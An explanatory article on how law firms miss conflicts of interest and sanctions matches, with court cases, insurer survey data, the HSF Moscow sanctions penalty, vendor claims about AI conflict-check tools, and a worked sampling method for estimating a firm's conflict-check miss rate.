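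In a Pennsylvania bankruptcy, the firm had a record, but it was wrong. Fredrikson's *Bankruptcy Rule 2014 in Practice* explains that an associate had filed a Wyoming lawsuit for two companies, Black Diamond Energy and PDH, but entered only Black Diamond as the client. Black Diamond later dropped out, leaving PDH as the only plaintiff. Nobody corrected the file, and the associate died. Four years later, Black Diamond asked the firm to handle its bankruptcy. PDH was its largest secured creditor, with $32 million at stake according to Santoni (2026), in *Judge 'Can't Ignore' Missed Atty Conflict In Oil Firm's Ch. 11*. The firm's conflict check did not reveal that PDH had been a client.

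The judge accepted that the firm had acted reasonably in not discovering the error in its records. He found it much harder to believe that its lawyers had read the Wyoming court papers without noticing that their own firm had represented PDH, a connection he made himself in less than an hour. In March 2026 he ordered a hearing for more evidence, which the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania (2026) later moved to 29 May.

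A firm can use court papers to check its client records for gaps, because those papers usually show which lawyers represented which party. It can list the parties its lawyers have represented in court and look for each one in its client records. If 40 of 2,000 are missing, the records lack 2% of the firm's litigation clients, and no search of those records could find them. The test doesn't cover clients whom the firm only advised on contracts, because that work leaves no court record.

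Newly hired lawyers can bring conflicts that a firm knows about and mishandles. NWSidebar's *Court of Appeals Affirms Disqualification for Former Client Conflict* (2025) describes a firm that was suing a recreational vehicle dealer when a lawyer who had been defending the dealer joined it. The defendants learned of the move and objected, and a Washington appeals court upheld the firm's disqualification in October 2025. The lawyer's old and new cases were nearly identical, and the firm had not met the state's conditions for an ethical wall, which keeps a lawyer away from a matter and its files. Daily Journal's *Judge disqualifies Blackstone Law over attorney's conflict in lawsuit* (2025) reports that a month earlier a California judge had tentatively disqualified Blackstone Law from a wage case because a new lawyer there had advised the defendant. Both firms probably knew where their new lawyers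 had worked, so these look like mistakes of judgement.

*Can You Be Disqualified Because of Someone Else's Former Client?* (Stewart, 2025) describes a hypothetical case that is harder to catch. A firm searches for an opposing party and finds nothing. Months later, the other side's lawyers write that one of the firm's offices across the country recently hired an associate who used to represent that party.

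Law firms can learn of missed matches more easily than banks can. A listed customer whom a bank has missed will keep quiet, but a former client who recognises its old lawyers on the other side has a strong reason to object. Such objections are most likely in lawsuits, where filings name the lawyers, and less likely from an affiliate that doesn't know its parent once hired the firm. Former clients may also notice and do nothing. Hinshaw's *Recent Developments in Risk Management* warns that a former client who does not act promptly risks losing the right to seek disqualification. So the conflicts that reach the courts are a biased sample, like the missed matches that appear in sanctions penalties.

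### What insurers' data show

Legal malpractice insurers see some of the conflicts that never lead to a published ruling. EPIC, an insurance broker, surveyed 13 of these insurers in 2026. Together they insure more than 80% of the Am Law 200, the 200 American law firms with the highest revenue. Six of the 13 ranked conflicts of interest as the most common or second most common error behind claims. PropertyCasualty360's *Legal malpractice claims severity continues troubling trend* (2024) reports that nine insurers did so in the 2024 survey.

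The drop from nine to six doesn't show that firms now miss fewer conflicts, because other errors may have become more common and a ranking doesn't count conflicts. The category also mixes different failures. Eileen Garczynski, who wrote both surveys, says conflicts are often missed, poorly documented or not rechecked as a matter develops. In 2024 she also said that many lawyers disregard their firms' procedures.

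### AI in conflict checks

Public accounts of AI in conflict checks come mostly from companies that sell it. Intapp's *Your analyst isn’t the bottleneck. Your process is* describes an analyst who spends hours on one matter, working out by hand which companies belong to the same group, chasing missing information and checking spreadsheets of clients' own rules. In Intapp's product, AI agents map the corporate group, run the search and sort the results by type of relationship and risk before the analyst opens the matter. Intapp argues that people should still make the decision, and gives no error rate.

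An analyst who works from the AI's report can reject a false alarm but will probably not notice a company that the AI left out. If a corporate group has 40 subsidiaries and the AI lists 38, the list still looks complete. A firm can measure these omissions by having analysts map the group themselves, before they see the AI's version, for a random sample of matters. The comparison also needs a rule for companies that only the AI found, since analysts miss some too.

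Glade claims that manual checks miss 25% to 30% of potential conflicts. Measuring this requires finding the conflicts that manual checks missed in a representative set of matters, so a buyer should ask Glade who did that and how. "Potential conflicts" may also include harmless matches, such as a former client whose old matter is unrelated to the new one. Even if the figure is right, it describes manual checks, but a buyer needs to know what the software misses.

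The ABA's main ethics opinion on generative AI, from July 2024, does not set an accuracy standard for conflict checks. It does give firms a reason to test their tools, because it accepts that a lawyer who has tested a tool on a smaller set of documents may not need to check all its later output by hand. It also warns that a tool that learns from user input could reveal one client's information to lawyers on the wrong side of an ethical wall. Conflict databases are especially sensitive because a new entry can reveal that a company is planning a takeover. Seven of the 13 insurers in EPIC's survey had seen more AI-related claims in the past year, but EPIC does not link those claims to conflict checks.

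### Sanctions checks at law firms

Law firms must also avoid dealing with sanctioned people and organisations. In March 2025 OFSI announced a £465,000 penalty on the Moscow office of Herbert Smith Freehills, a large international firm that advises its own clients on sanctions. The office had made six payments to sanctioned banks or their subsidiaries in the last week of May 2022, as it was closing. WilmerHale's *Law firm agrees to pay £465,000 for breaches of Russia sanctions* (2025) calls the penalty the first enforcement action against a law firm over the Russia sanctions.

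| Payment | Amount | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| To Sberbank, to clear an overdraft that a bank fee had caused | £39.71 | Staff apparently did not screen it |
| To Sovcombank Life, for three insurance invoices | £3,903.76 | Staff wrongly concluded that sanctions on its parent bank did not apply |
| To a departing employee's account at Sberbank | £13,216.32 | Staff apparently did not screen it |
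| To a local firm's account at Alfa-Bank, for a lease transfer | £3,915,232.31 | Staff skipped the agreed screening process |

OFSI's *HSF Moscow Penalty* (2025), a blog post on the case, lists inadequate due diligence and sanctions screening, along with the hasty closure, as the main causes. OFSI's full notice describes failures by people rather than a fault in the software. The office had an established screening system, but nobody appears to have run it on the five smaller payments. Senior finance staff bypassed the process for the sixth, which made up 99.6% of the money, two months after the London office had told them not to pay into Alfa-Bank accounts. They already knew that Sovcombank was under sanctions, and relied on an informal reply from London when they decided that its wholly owned insurance company was not.

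So none of the six payments was a missed match, and the penalty is little evidence of how often law firms' screening software misses names. The payments also came to light in an unusual way. Staff noticed the Alfa-Bank error within hours, the London office reported it the next day, and an internal investigation then found the other five.

The FCA found that screening software at some financial firms missed names. In its notice about the review, the SRA draws law firms' attention to that finding and to the weaknesses of firms that relied on outside screening companies. It lists stress-testing after changes to the sanctions rules as an example of good practice, and says larger law firms are likely to find the whole FCA report useful. It does not tell firms to estimate a miss rate. A law firm that buys its screening could still test it by planting listed names, as banks do.

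### Re-checking cleared matters

Suppose a law firm opens 4,000 matters a year. Its search flags 100 of them, and its lawyers find real conflicts in 60. Another 20 conflicts are among the 3,900 matters the search did not flag. The firm has missed 20 of 80 conflicts, a false-negative rate of 25%, although only one in 195 unflagged matters has a conflict.

If reviewers re-check 540 random cleared matters, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20 missed conflicts. That sample is 14% of the cleared matters, the same share as the 138,000 customers at the example bank. True matches at the bank are 200 times rarer than conflicts are at the law firm.

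Glade estimates that a manual check takes 45 to 90 minutes, so checking 540 matters would take roughly 400 to 800 hours. The firm could spread this over the year, at about ten matters a week. The table assumes one hour per matter and reviewers who make no mistakes.

| Matters re-checked | Hours | A typical result | Estimated misses | Plausible range | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
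| 540 | 540 | 3 found | 22 | 6 to 60 | 9% to 50% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 8 found | 21 | 12 to 36 | 17% to 38% |
| 3,900 | 3,900 | 20 found | 20 | 20 | 25% |

The smallest sample can show that the firm misses conflicts, but not whether it misses a tenth of them or half. If reviewers find nothing in 540 matters, up to 20 misses are still plausible, so the miss rate could be as high as 25%. For a useful estimate, the firm needs a sample about the size of the one in the second row, which would take one person most of a year to review. Unlike the bank, the firm could re-check everything, which would take two or three people a year.

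A second lawyer should also read the 40 matters that the search flagged and the first lawyer cleared. If 5 of them were conflicts, the firm would have missed 25 of 85, or 29%. The firm should report those 5 separately, because they are errors of judgement that better software would not have prevented.

### What stands in the way

The re-check can find only the conflicts revealed by the information the reviewers use. Suppose 8 of the 20 missed conflicts involve a client who is in the firm's records under another name, 7 involve affiliates that a company register would reveal, and 5 depend on facts the firm never recorded, like the Texas assistant's old job. If reviewers rerun the original search, they will find none of the 20. With a better search and access to company registers, they could find 15, so even if they re-checked all 3,900 matters, they would calculate a false-negative rate of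 15/75, or 20%. To find the other 5, they would have to ask people, for example by showing lawyers, assistants and recent recruits the names of the parties in each sampled matter and asking whether they had ever worked for or against those parties.

Confidentiality limits how much those people can say. The Model Rules let lawyers who change firms disclose some information to detect conflicts, but not if it would harm the client or compromise legal privilege. A new lawyer may therefore have to leave a secret merger off the list. Reviewers also need to see matters from across the firm, including some behind ethical walls, which makes an outside auditor difficult to use. The firm's own conflicts staff can do the review, as long as none of them re-checks their own decisions.

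Party lists are often incomplete when a matter opens. A reviewer who starts from the intake form will repeat its omissions, so it is better to start from the contracts or court papers in the file. A few weeks into a matter, these may name a lender or guarantor whom nobody mentioned at intake.

Corporate groups also change. If a client buys the firm's opponent in June, a search in April could not have found the conflict. Reviewers therefore need ownership information as it stood on the day of the original search. They should count later conflicts separately, because the remedy is to search again during the matter, whenever a party joins or the firm hires someone.

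Skilled reviewers are expensive, but conflicts staff can do most of the work by re-checking the 540 matters and sending lawyers only the new matches. If there are 30 new matches and each takes an hour, the legal review takes 30 hours. Some decisions will remain doubtful, especially those about affiliates. If the sample contains three missed conflicts and one involves an affiliate that a court might not count, the firm should report two estimates, 22 misses (27%) with it and 14 (19%) without it.

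A firm must deal with any conflict its reviewers find, and may have to give up a paying client. This discourages firms from looking, just as the duty to report breaches discourages banks. But a law firm gains more than a bank does from looking early. If it re-checks matters in their first month, it may lose only a few weeks' fees on each conflict it finds, whereas Sheppard Mullin had worked 10,000 hours before it found out about a conflict.
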